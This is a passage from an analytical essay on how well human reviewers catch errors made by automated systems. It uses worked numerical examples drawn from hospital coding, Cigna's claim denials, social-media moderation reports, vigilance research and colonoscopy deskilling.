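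Audits only partly correct the imbalance. Suppose a wrong code adds $1,000 to a payment, and an auditor has a 5% chance of finding it. If the hospital only has to return the money when caught, it still gains $950 on average by leaving the code in place. Cancelling that gain would require a $19,000 fine on top of the repayment. But deleting a correct code of the same value loses the hospital $1,000 every time. A hospital that cared only about money would tell its coders to keep any high-paying code they were unsure of.

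Even if the software is neutral, bills can be biased when coders catch more of the errors that lower payments than of those that raise them. Suppose the software makes 100 wrong suggestions, 50 that would each raise a payment by $1,000 and 50 that would each lower one by $1,000. If coders catch 40% of the first kind and 80% of the second, 30 overpayments and 10 underpayments remain. The coders have caught 60% of the errors overall, but the hospital has overbilled by a net $20,000. To detect this bias, an auditor has to measure the catch rate separately for each kind of error, just as the Greek grading experiment had to separate harsh grades from lenient ones.

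The Kaohsiung figures are consistent with this kind of bias but don't demonstrate it. The coders' codes were worth more than the program's in nearly all the departments where the two differed, but honest coders would produce the same result by restoring missing main diagnoses. Someone with no stake in the payment would have to recode a sample of the stays blind to distinguish bias from honest correction.

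### Cigna's batches of denials

An insurer gains from the opposite error. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a March 2023 article by ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, describes Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it considers a given test or treatment medically necessary. When a doctor's bill arrives, the software checks its procedure and diagnosis codes against the list. If the pair is on the list, Cigna pays. Otherwise, the claim goes to one of Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors, to sign the denial.

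Cigna's medical directors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents that ProPublica obtained. Former employees said the directors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

The system's savings depended on cheap sign-off. Former executives told ProPublica that a traditional denial, in which a nurse and a doctor reviewed the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had simply paid many small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, expecting to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. At the costs the executives gave, fully reviewing each denial would have used up the savings.

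Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna adds that it uses the process for about 50 low-cost procedures, that patients have already received the treatment by the time it is used, and that the savings go to the employers and other clients who pay for the care. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

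A fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm by the usual definition. Whether it is also AI matters little for the sign-off, because a doctor can rubber-stamp the output of a lookup table as easily as that of a neural network. The software's simplicity does affect which errors a reviewer needs to catch. A program that compares two codes will rarely compare them wrongly. It is more likely that the list omits a good reason for the test, or that the patient's doctor entered the wrong diagnosis code. A director who sees only the codes and the policy has little chance of spotting either error.

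ProPublica's article opens with a patient whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna denied the claim as not medically necessary. When the patient appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's decision suggests that access to records doesn't guarantee a better review, although one case can't show how often this happens.

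Cigna also says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx. This is compatible with ProPublica's figures, since the 300,000 denials would be the other 6% if about five million claims went through the system in those two months. But the 94% covers only the software's decisions, because no doctor sees a claim that matches. Neither ProPublica nor Cigna says how many of the mismatched claims the directors approved for payment, which is the number needed to judge the sign-off.

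Appeals can't show how often the denials were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, according to one of the documents. Patients who didn't appeal might have accepted that the denial was right, or decided that a bill of a few hundred dollars wasn't worth the trouble. Some never received a bill, since Cigna says doctors in its network shouldn't charge patients for care denied this way.

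### What the court has and hasn't decided

Cigna's customers filed a class action in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of it to continue. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they would make a valid case. The judge wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm. That would violate a California law that lets only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional refuse care as medically unnecessary. The judge has not found that Cigna's doctors worked this way.

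The order contains one finding based on evidence. A Cigna medical officer stated that Cigna had not sent three of the six plaintiffs the letter that goes out with PxDx denials, so PxDx had not handled their insurance claims. The plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence, and the judge dismissed their legal claims about the software. Patients evidently find it hard to tell whether software played a part in a denial.

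The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits. The remaining claims are that Cigna breached its duty to plan members and engaged in unfair competition under California law. Three plaintiffs still had claims after the ruling, but one left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remain.

Later that month, both sides asked the judge to approve a new timetable in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Under the timetable, the plaintiffs would ask in October 2026 to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied in this way, and Cigna would reply in January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. The allegation of rubber-stamping is still unproven. The plaintiffs could win without showing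 how many denials were wrong, because their case is about who made the decisions.

### What 1.2 seconds can prove

Review time is better at ruling out checks than at confirming them. If a proper check takes at least *m* seconds and reviewers spend an average of *T* seconds per item, then:

Share of items properly checked ≤ T/m

If opening a patient's file and finding the relevant note takes at least 30 seconds, an average of 1.2 seconds per claim means the directors could have done this for at most 4% of the claims. If they only compared two codes with a policy, and this took three seconds, the limit is 40%. The average therefore nearly rules out a review of patient records, but it is weaker evidence against a quick check of the codes.

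Cigna's lawyers state in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. They call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but give no alternative.

According to a Cigna spreadsheet that ProPublica saw, one director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. A full-time employee works about 340 hours in two months, so even a director who did nothing else would have had about ten seconds for each claim. This limit doesn't depend on the disputed figure. The 1970s death-certificate verifiers, by comparison, had a little over a minute for each certificate.

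The average of 1.2 seconds per claim is harder to interpret because doctors review claims in batches. Cigna says it sends a doctor no more than 50 claims at a time, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. At 1.2 seconds per claim, a batch of 50 takes one minute. A doctor could reasonably settle 50 vitamin D claims in that time if they all had the same unlisted diagnosis code, because there would be only one question to answer. A minute would be far too short for a batch with many different procedures. Review times could also vary widely between batches. If nine batches of 50 took ten seconds each and a tenth took eight and a half minutes, the average would still be 1.2 seconds per claim.

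A short review time also doesn't show that the denials were wrong. A director who approves every denial unread would wrongly deny 3,000 of 300,000 claims if Cigna's list is right for 99% of mismatched claims, and 60,000 if it is right for only 80%, but the time records would look the same. Longer reviews wouldn't show whether the denials were right either, since Beck and colleagues' participants spent as long on the items they got wrong as on those they got right.

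Finding out how many denials were wrong would require independent doctors to judge a random sample of mismatched claims blind, using the full records. The sample would have to include any claims that directors chose to pay. Seeding batches with claims that a director ought to approve would be cheaper, but it works only if directors can recognize those claims from the information on the screen. If they can't, they can't catch those errors even if they spend longer on each claim.

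## Content moderation

Social media moderators mostly see posts that a classifier scores too low for automatic removal but too high to ignore, so they never see most of the violations it misses. Cigna's doctors similarly saw only the claims that software had already marked for refusal.

### How selection distorts the agreement rate

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break its rules.

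| Classifier's score | What happens | Posts | Posts that break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | Software removes them | 600 | 580 |
| 0.5 to 0.95 | A moderator decides | 400 | 200 |
| Below 0.5 | They stay up | 99,000 | 220 |

If a score above 0.5 counts as a machine decision that a post breaks the rules, and the moderators never make a mistake, they will confirm 200 of the 400 decisions they see and reject the other 200. They will therefore agree with the classifier half the time, even though it is wrong on only 440 of the 100,000 posts (20 + 200 + 220), which makes it 99.6% accurate. A manager who judged the classifier by the moderators' decisions would wrongly conclude that it is right only half the time.

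These perfect moderators also catch only 45% of the classifier's errors, because the 20 wrong removals and the 220 missed violations never reach them. To find the missed violations, someone would have to label a random sample of the posts that stayed up. A sample of 1,000 would contain about two violations, and people easily overlook ones that rare.

The agreement rate changes whenever the company moves a threshold. If it also sent moderators the 600 posts with the highest scores, agreement would rise from 50% to 78% with the same software and moderators. A rising rate can therefore mean that the software has improved, that moderators have stopped checking, or that they are getting easier posts.

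Some evidence indicates that moderators do useful work in the middle band. *Platforms on the hook* (Vargas Penagos, 2025), citing a European Commission impact assessment, reports that wrong removals and appeals both increased during the COVID-19 pandemic, when platforms had fewer moderators and relied more on software. The increase suggests that moderators had been preventing some wrong removals, but it doesn't show what share they caught.

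### What the platforms' accuracy figures measure

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation, and since July 2025 they have had to use a common template. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first reports to use the template from eight platforms, covering the second half of 2025. The platforms had to report the accuracy of their automated moderation, its *precision* (the share of flagged posts that broke the rules) and its *recall* (the share of rule-breaking posts that the software flagged).

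If all three figures come from the same set of posts, they also reveal what share of that set broke the rules. Call this share *v*. Then:

Accuracy = 1 − v × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The first term in the brackets counts missed violations and the second counts false alarms, both per rule-breaking post. Solving for *v* gives the last column of this table.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of posts breaking the rules |
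|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |

Facebook's software missed nearly half of the violations, but its accuracy still rounded to 100% because violations were so rare. YouTube's software flagged about 15 of every 10,000 violations, so a program that flagged nothing would have been almost as accurate. Such a low figure suggests that YouTube defined recall (the share of violations flagged) in some unusual way, especially as it reported recall of 99.96% for ads.

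TikTok's figures look better than Facebook's, but they are consistent with each other only if nearly every post in the test broke the rules, so the test can't have used a random sample of uploads. TikTok may have used posts that its systems had already flagged, in which case its recall leaves out the violations that nobody noticed. The two recall figures therefore don't show that TikTok's software misses fewer violations than Facebook's. Snapchat's figures (84% accuracy, 94% precision and 95% recall) aren't consistent with any value of *v*, so they must come from different sets of posts or from averages.

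Overall figures can also hide poor results in particular languages. The template calls for separate figures for each of the 24 official EU languages, but only Facebook and Instagram supplied them. According to older leaked Meta documents cited by the digital rights group EFF, the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time.

### Which decisions involved a person

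Platforms must also send a *statement of reasons* for each restriction to a public EU database. The eight platforms sent about 630 million statements in six months, and each has fields for how much software was involved in detecting the post and making the decision. In principle, researchers could use these fields to count the decisions that involved a person.

Trujillo and colleagues found that the platforms' two sets of records contradict each other. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions in the database as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although Meta's own reports describe extensive automation. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions in the database as partly automated, but reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, which the researchers consider implausible because X usually made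 them on the day the post appeared.

Even a correct "partly automated" label would not show that anyone checked the post. Vargas Penagos uses the term *quasi-automation* for systems in which people have only nominal control and mainly rubber-stamp the output. In a 2023 data protection case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice treated a program's output as an automated decision when it plays a determining role in someone else's decision. Vargas Penagos argues that the same reasoning applies to content moderation. But the Digital Services Act allows automated moderation with safeguards and doesn't require a person to review every decision.

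Hutchinson (2026) reports in *TikTok continues to add users in EU* that TikTok's moderation staff has shrunk significantly since 2024 while its EU audience has grown. A smaller staff can still check posts carefully if software sends it fewer of them, so the decline alone is weak evidence about the quality of review.

### Appeals and reversals

Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since the Digital Services Act took effect, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. Users can also turn to independent dispute bodies. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that these bodies have reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved.

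As with appeals against Cigna's denials, neither figure is an error rate, because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 40% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 5% of the others do, the platform receives 85 appeals. Flawless reviewers would reverse 40 of these, or 47%, although only 10% of the removals were wrong, and they would never see the other 60 mistakes.

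If every reversal was right, at least 4% of the removals were errors (40 of 1,000). But some reversals may reflect a change in the rules or new information from the user. A rejected appeal doesn't prove that the removal was right. If the second reviewer can see the first decision, the appeal is a form of dependent verification, and the census clerks missed many errors when they checked work that way. Vargas Penagos notes that Meta's early reports under the Act left it unclear whether people or software handled appeals.

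Most appeals also concern posts that a platform took down, so they provide little evidence about violations that it left up. Some dispute bodies also accept complaints about potentially violating content that is still online. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists these among the disputes the body handles, along with removed posts and suspended accounts, but such cases arise only when someone notices the post and cares enough to complain.

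Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) state that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, a figure that doesn't depend on appeals. The denominator is all content, which was hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of 200 billion would be 200 million wrong removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put all removals at less than 1% of content. If both figures were at their limits, one removal in ten would have been wrong.

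Meta estimates how much violating content remains by having people label samples. In late 2025, the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how people labeled the samples. A catch rate measured against these labels could therefore have changed even if moderators had worked exactly as before. Meta is now starting to use AI in these measurements. If that AI misses the same violations as the software that removes posts, the estimates will leave them out. Schroeder and colleagues found a similar effect, in which scores rose when a model's suggestions had influenced the reference labels.

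### The same ten comments

A more direct approach is to compare what software, moderators and users decide about the same posts. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) does this with ten real comments from the news portal AOL, two each for violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual content and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). OpenWeb, which runs the comment sections, had recorded what its software and a professional moderator did with each comment. It then asked 863 registered users whether the comments should stay up, which produced 8,588 decisions. The users didn't know the earlier decisions.

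The software published seven of the ten comments, and the moderators approved five. They agreed on six. Of the other four, the software published three that a moderator then blocked and held back one, a hate speech comment, that a moderator approved. Users wanted to keep the comments up in 66% of their decisions. Their decisions matched the software's 65% of the time and the moderators' 54%, and most users would have kept all three comments that the software published and the moderators blocked.

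The moderators clearly didn't approve everything the software did, but the study doesn't establish whether they caught its errors, because it has no reference answer and Barnoy warns against treating the professionals as a gold standard. Users may tolerate more than a publisher does. In more than a third of their decisions to keep a comment, they explained that it was toxic, but not toxic enough to remove.

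Despite thousands of user decisions, the study covered only ten comments. Software and moderators agreed on six of them, so their true rate of agreement could plausibly lie anywhere between 26% and 88%. If the software had chosen seven comments to publish at random and the moderators five, they would still have agreed on about five of the ten. The researcher and the company also picked the comments as typical examples of violations, and every one had reached a moderator. The 60% agreement rate therefore can't be generalized to ordinary comments, most of which are presumably harmless.

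Some of the apparent disagreements may not be real. When OpenWeb's software publishes a comment, it also sends the comment to a moderator for checking, so publishing a doubtful comment may be a decision about the order of work as much as a judgment of the comment. Barnoy doesn't report whether the moderators saw the software's choice, so the study can't show how far it influenced them. Even without a label, a moderator who could see that a comment was already live would have known that the software had published it.

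### Advice in disputes between customers and merchants

*Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how advice influences people's judgments. It used 100 disputes from Dianping, a Chinese review site, in which a customer had complained and a merchant had replied. Fifty people each judged 70 disputes on a five-point scale from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the customer. Half of them also saw advice labeled as AI, which the researchers had written using the verdicts and reasons of Dianping's volunteer reviewers.

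To measure bias, the researchers added details to some disputes that shouldn't have changed the outcome, such as a threat, a technical term or an irrelevant sentence. When people had no advice, five kinds of detail made them favour the merchant more.

| Detail added to the dispute | Without advice | Effect of the "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of punishment | Favored the merchant | Weaker bias |
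| Offer or demand of compensation | Favored the merchant | Weaker bias |
| Technical language | Favored the merchant | Weaker bias, no longer significant |
| Extra length | Favored the merchant | Weaker bias |
| Appeal to the platform's rules | Favored the merchant | Stronger bias |
| Link to an outside source | No significant bias | New bias towards the merchant |

When a dispute contained a threat, support for the customer was 12 percentage points higher among people who saw advice. When it contained an appeal to the rules, support for the merchant was 8 points higher with advice. One participant explained, "Since AI has cited rules, it indicates that they are reliable." Another trusted the links more because AI had supposedly verified them, although nobody had and the links led nowhere.

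These results are weaker evidence of careful judgement than they seem. For each dispute, the advice supported the same side whether or not the researchers had added a detail such as a threat or technical language. A participant who copied the advice every time would have shown no bias from these details, so the smaller biases may come partly from people following the advice rather than thinking harder about the dispute. The advice also always matched the volunteers' verdict. Because Li and colleagues never made it deliberately wrong, the experiment did not measure how often participants catch errors.

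The effect sizes are also uncertain. The paper prints the same test statistic for three different results, and in at least one case the statistic doesn't match the reported significance level, so some of the numbers are probably copying errors. The amplified biases are still worth taking seriously, because the participants' explanations describe a plausible mistake. They assumed the AI had checked something that it had only mentioned or left unchallenged.

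Participants moved towards the customer when the reasons in the advice were criticisms of the side it opposed. Reasons that were only praise for the favored side made no significant difference. If a platform shows moderators why a classifier flagged a post, the wording of that explanation could therefore change their decisions.

### Pace, scores and missing reasons

Much less is public about professional moderators' working conditions. The reports under the Digital Services Act list moderators by language, but a headcount doesn't show how long each person has for a post. Li and colleagues advised their participants to take a break after ten disputes a day, but they based that number on the usual workload of Dianping's volunteers, which is a poor guide to a paid moderator's shift.

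Quality scores may also mislead if they measure the share of a moderator's sampled decisions that an auditor confirms. An auditor who sees the moderator's label first will miss errors for the same reason that the census verifiers did. A moderator may also score well by predicting how the auditor will apply a disputed rule, which isn't quite the same as judging the post well.

In a case decided by the Oversight Board, two Meta reviewers had wrongly removed a news post about the Taliban, even though Meta's rules allow news reporting on such groups. Meta couldn't explain why, because moderators didn't have to document their reasons beyond classifying the violation. Nobody could tell afterwards whether the reviewers had misread the post, misunderstood the rule or followed an earlier decision. The Oversight Board took the two matching mistakes as a sign that the rules weren't well understood.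 That is likely, but anchoring could also explain the match if the second reviewer knew what the first had decided.

The post then waited in a queue for possible mistakes. Meta told the Oversight Board that it wasn't reviewed again because of the number of Urdu-speaking reviewers and because automated systems had given other posts higher priority. Meta restored the post only after the Board selected the user's appeal. Software can thus affect both which posts reviewers see and which mistakes they get to correct.

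### The speech that software flagged 45 times

In May 2023, a small Pakistani news outlet posted a video of a politician's speech to parliament. Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) quotes him saying that conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged." He compared this to a supposed ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to control the flooding of the Nile, and included himself among those who deserved it.

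The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) concerns an outlet's post about a speech in Pakistan's parliament. Meta's automated systems flagged the post 45 times between June and September, but ordinary reviewers looked at only two of the resulting reports. The first reviewer found no violation, and the second decided that the post broke the rule against inciting violence. The post stayed up because the outlet belonged to a program that gives some accounts an extra review. Meta's policy experts then found no violation, and the Board agreed when Meta referred the case to it.

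Repeated flags can make removal almost certain even when the overcorrection rate is low. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly removing a post like this one, and one such decision is enough to take it down. The chance of removal is then 19% with two independent reviews and about 99% (1 − 0.9⁴⁵) with 45. A reviewer who learns of the earlier flags should not treat them as 45 independent assessments, since they all came from one company's systems analyzing the same video.

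The second reviewer seems to have made a mistake in one part of the decision, though not necessarily in the rest, by overlooking Meta's exception for posts that report a threat to raise awareness of it. The post came from a news outlet, and its caption described the strong reaction in parliament without endorsing the speech. A reviewer who knew of the exception could have applied it without expertise in Pakistani politics. At the time, the exception appeared only in Meta's internal guidance, and Meta later added it to the public rules.

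The reviewer's reading of the speech itself is harder to call a mistake. The policy covers aspirations and calls for violence as well as direct threats, and the politician did speak of hanging people. The Board concluded that he was speaking figuratively after considering the whole speech and the upcoming election, and consulting experts on Pakistan's language and political culture. A competent reviewer who saw only the video and its caption might reasonably have decided otherwise.

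A single reference answer would count both kinds of decision the same way. Several experts could instead recode a sample blind, with only the context that moderators have. The posts on which they all agree can be used to count errors. Posts on which they split need a separate count, because a moderator who departs from the majority may only be taking a defensible side. Experts should also judge some posts with the fuller context that the Board had. If this changes their answers, moderators need more information.

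## Attention, workload and loss of skill

Giving moderators more context helps only if they read it. As the software makes fewer wrong suggestions, reviewers may look less closely at each item. After years of approving suggestions, they may also no longer know enough to recognize a wrong one.

### A lower catch rate and better records

Suppose a program mislabels 10% of items and reviewers catch 70% of its errors. A new version mislabels only 1%, and the catch rate falls to 40%.

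| Per 1,000 items | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 100 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 70 | 4 |
| Errors left | 30 | 6 |
| Items reviewed for each error caught | 14 | 250 |

The finished records contain a fifth as many errors as before, although the reviewers catch a smaller share of the software's errors. Most of the improvement comes from the software, because the new version would leave only 10 errors per 1,000 items with no review at all. Reviewers who still caught 70% of those errors would have left 3 instead of 6. An office that tracks only its finished records will see a large improvement and have no reason to look into the review.

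If a bad software update returned the error rate to 10% and reviewers still caught only 40% of errors, 60 errors would remain per 1,000 items, twice as many as at the start.

The catch rate may fall partly because developers fix the easy errors first, as in the example of the misspelled emissions figures. But research on rare targets suggests that people's behavior changes too.

### Looking for something rare

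The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in detection the longer people watch for an occasional signal. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a moving pointer for two hours, and they missed more of its rare double jumps after the first half hour. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A suggested code also stays on the screen, so a coder whose attention slips for ten seconds can look again. The vigilance decrement therefore applies more directly to watching a live video stream than to checking records.

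The *low-prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and it doesn't depend on the signals being brief. Wolfe and colleagues, who first studied it in visual search, found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

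Having several people vote may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the average student missed 51% of them, and the majority vote of seven students appeared to miss slightly more. If each person misses a target with probability *m*, independently of the others, then:

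Chance that a majority of three misses it = m³ + 3m²(1 − m)

This is lower than *m* only if *m* is below one half. In the example above, three reviewers voting on the suggestions would raise the catch rate from 70% to 78% with the old program but lower it from 40% to 35% with the new one.

### Higher standards of proof or wandering minds

People might miss rare targets because they get worse at recognizing them or because they want stronger evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much stronger evidence, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change reliably. The 1.80 figure is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to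 report larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias.

A higher standard of proof also reduces overcorrection, which can make a low catch rate less harmful than it looks. Suppose the reviewers in the example wrongly changed 2% of the old program's right suggestions. With the new program, 1,000 items could turn out in several ways:

| Reviewers' behavior with the new program | Catch rate | Overcorrection rate | Missed errors | Spoiled labels | Total wrong |
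|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check as before | 70% | 2% | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Skip three items in seven at random | 40% | 1.1% | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Want stronger evidence before objecting | 40% | 0.2% | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Don't review at all | 0% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The third row uses the standard signal detection model, in which the evidence of an error follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong labels. Only the reviewers in that row improve on the software. Those who check as before catch three more errors but also make about 18 more correct labels wrong, so their method is better only if missing an error does more than about six times as much harm as spoiling a correct label. That could easily be true for a missed credible threat, but it is less likely for a wrong subject heading.

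In the same model, a reviewer who wants to do the least harm should object when the evidence is at least this many times likelier for a wrong label than for a right one:

(1 − p)/p × (harm of a spoiled label ÷ harm of a missed error)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 9 at an error rate of 10% and 99 at 1%. Some of the low-prevalence effect may therefore be a reasonable response to rare errors. The effect becomes a problem when misses are much more harmful than false alarms, as in cancer screening.

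Another explanation is that reviewers' minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed rare targets. A reviewer whose mind wanders is more like one who skips items at random. If this were the whole explanation, people should also have become worse at telling targets from other items. Caruso and colleagues did not reliably find this, but their data do not rule out a small decline, so both explanations may be partly right.

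Laboratory miss rates may also be higher than those in ordinary offices. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, since this feedback keeps confirming that targets are rare. Most reviewers get no such feedback. In one study in their review, people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, a task much like checking a label. Mismatches were rare, and the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback.

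Without feedback, people sometimes widen a category instead as clear examples of it become scarce. A moderator who rarely sees real hate speech might then start flagging rude jokes, which would increase overcorrection. So a falling catch rate is a serious possibility when software improves, but it isn't inevitable.

### When skipping a check makes sense

In economics, *rational inattention* is the idea that people with limited capacity to process information use it where it is worth most. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) traces the idea to a 2003 paper by Sims. On this account, a reviewer may approve a suggestion without reading it because the time is better used elsewhere.

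*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes (nine look-ups of three minutes each) and an error that escapes wastes ten hours. If a full check always finds the error, it saves time overall only when more than 4.5% of drafts contain one (27 ÷ 600). The check saves an average of 60 minutes per draft at an error rate of 10%, but only 6 minutes at 1%, which is less than the 27 minutes it takes.

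The paper tested this on an AI reviewer that had been told the costs. In 96% of cases, the AI checked either every line or none, and it switched between the two at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. People may behave differently, but the results suggest that they could check only the riskiest line when a full check isn't worthwhile. That single look-up caught 32% of the flawed drafts, which makes it worthwhile at any error rate above about 1.6%.

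Reviewers may reasonably stop checking while others would still benefit from the checks, because the harm from an error can fall mostly on someone else, such as the patient who pays a miscoded bill or the person who receives a threat that a moderator missed. If a reviewer bears only a tenth of the harm, the error rate above which a full check is worthwhile for that reviewer rises from 4.5% to 45%.

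Employers could pay reviewers for accuracy, but this becomes expensive as software improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of a check at 10 cents, and a check always finds any error. The bonus for a correct label must be at least $1 when the software is wrong 10% of the time, $10 at 1% and $100 at 0.1%. The employer would also pay this bonus on nearly every item, because most suggestions are right anyway.

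Some evidence suggests that people make this trade-off. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which participants engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more noticeable. The bonus that made no difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment was probably too small to test this. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that better incentives improved the joint performance of people and AI, but also increased mental load, and participants completed fewer tasks.

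Rational inattention works only if reviewers know roughly how often the software is wrong, and reviewers who have stopped checking will not notice when its error rate changes.

### Volume, quotas and saved time

The evidence on how catch rates change with volume is mostly indirect. The death-certificate verifiers did well without time pressure, but the study's other favorable conditions may explain their results. Caruso and colleagues found no significant link between time limits and the size of the low-prevalence effect. Hurry could still do harm, because they tested whether time limits made that effect larger, and experiments with short limits often use simpler images.

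*Queue & AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why a backlog should reduce checking. Time spent on one item delays all the others, so each minute of checking causes more total delay when the queue is long. Reviewers should then check only items above a higher level of risk, and spend less effort on each of those. In this model, even reviewers who have no bias and never get tired check less when the number of risky items grows.

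Much therefore depends on how employers use the time that software saves. Suppose a coder spends 12 minutes on each of 40 hospital stays in an eight-hour day, and software cuts this to 8 minutes. The hospital could keep the quota at 40 and give the coder an extra 16 minutes for each of the ten hardest stays. Or it could raise the quota to 60, which would leave the coder no more time than before, and perhaps less, to find the bacterium in the third day's notes.

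Employers have made different choices about what to do with the time that automation saves. The National Library of Medicine moved people to difficult and popular articles, while TikTok cut its moderation staff. The Easy-ICD trial did not cover what a hospital would do with that time. Workers may also choose speed over quality. In an experiment by Chen, Gong and colleagues, professionals who had help from generative AI gave up some of the quality of their final work to save time.

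### Experienced doctors without their AI

Deskilling can affect both experts, who may get out of practice, and beginners, who may never learn the job. The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for precancerous growths called adenomas. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centers turned the AI on or off depending on the date, so the study could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

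| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma or cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience, so it seems unlikely that they forgot what an adenoma looks like within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which would be a change in attention more than a loss of knowledge.

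AI may not be the cause, however. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length, so the doctors may have been rushing. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

The results of the examinations with AI also need cautious interpretation. If doctors had lost only their ability to work alone, one would expect detection with AI to be at least as high as the original 28.4%. It was 25.3%, though the difference could be due to chance. Hurry or a change in patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI, as could deskilling if the AI made up for only part of it.

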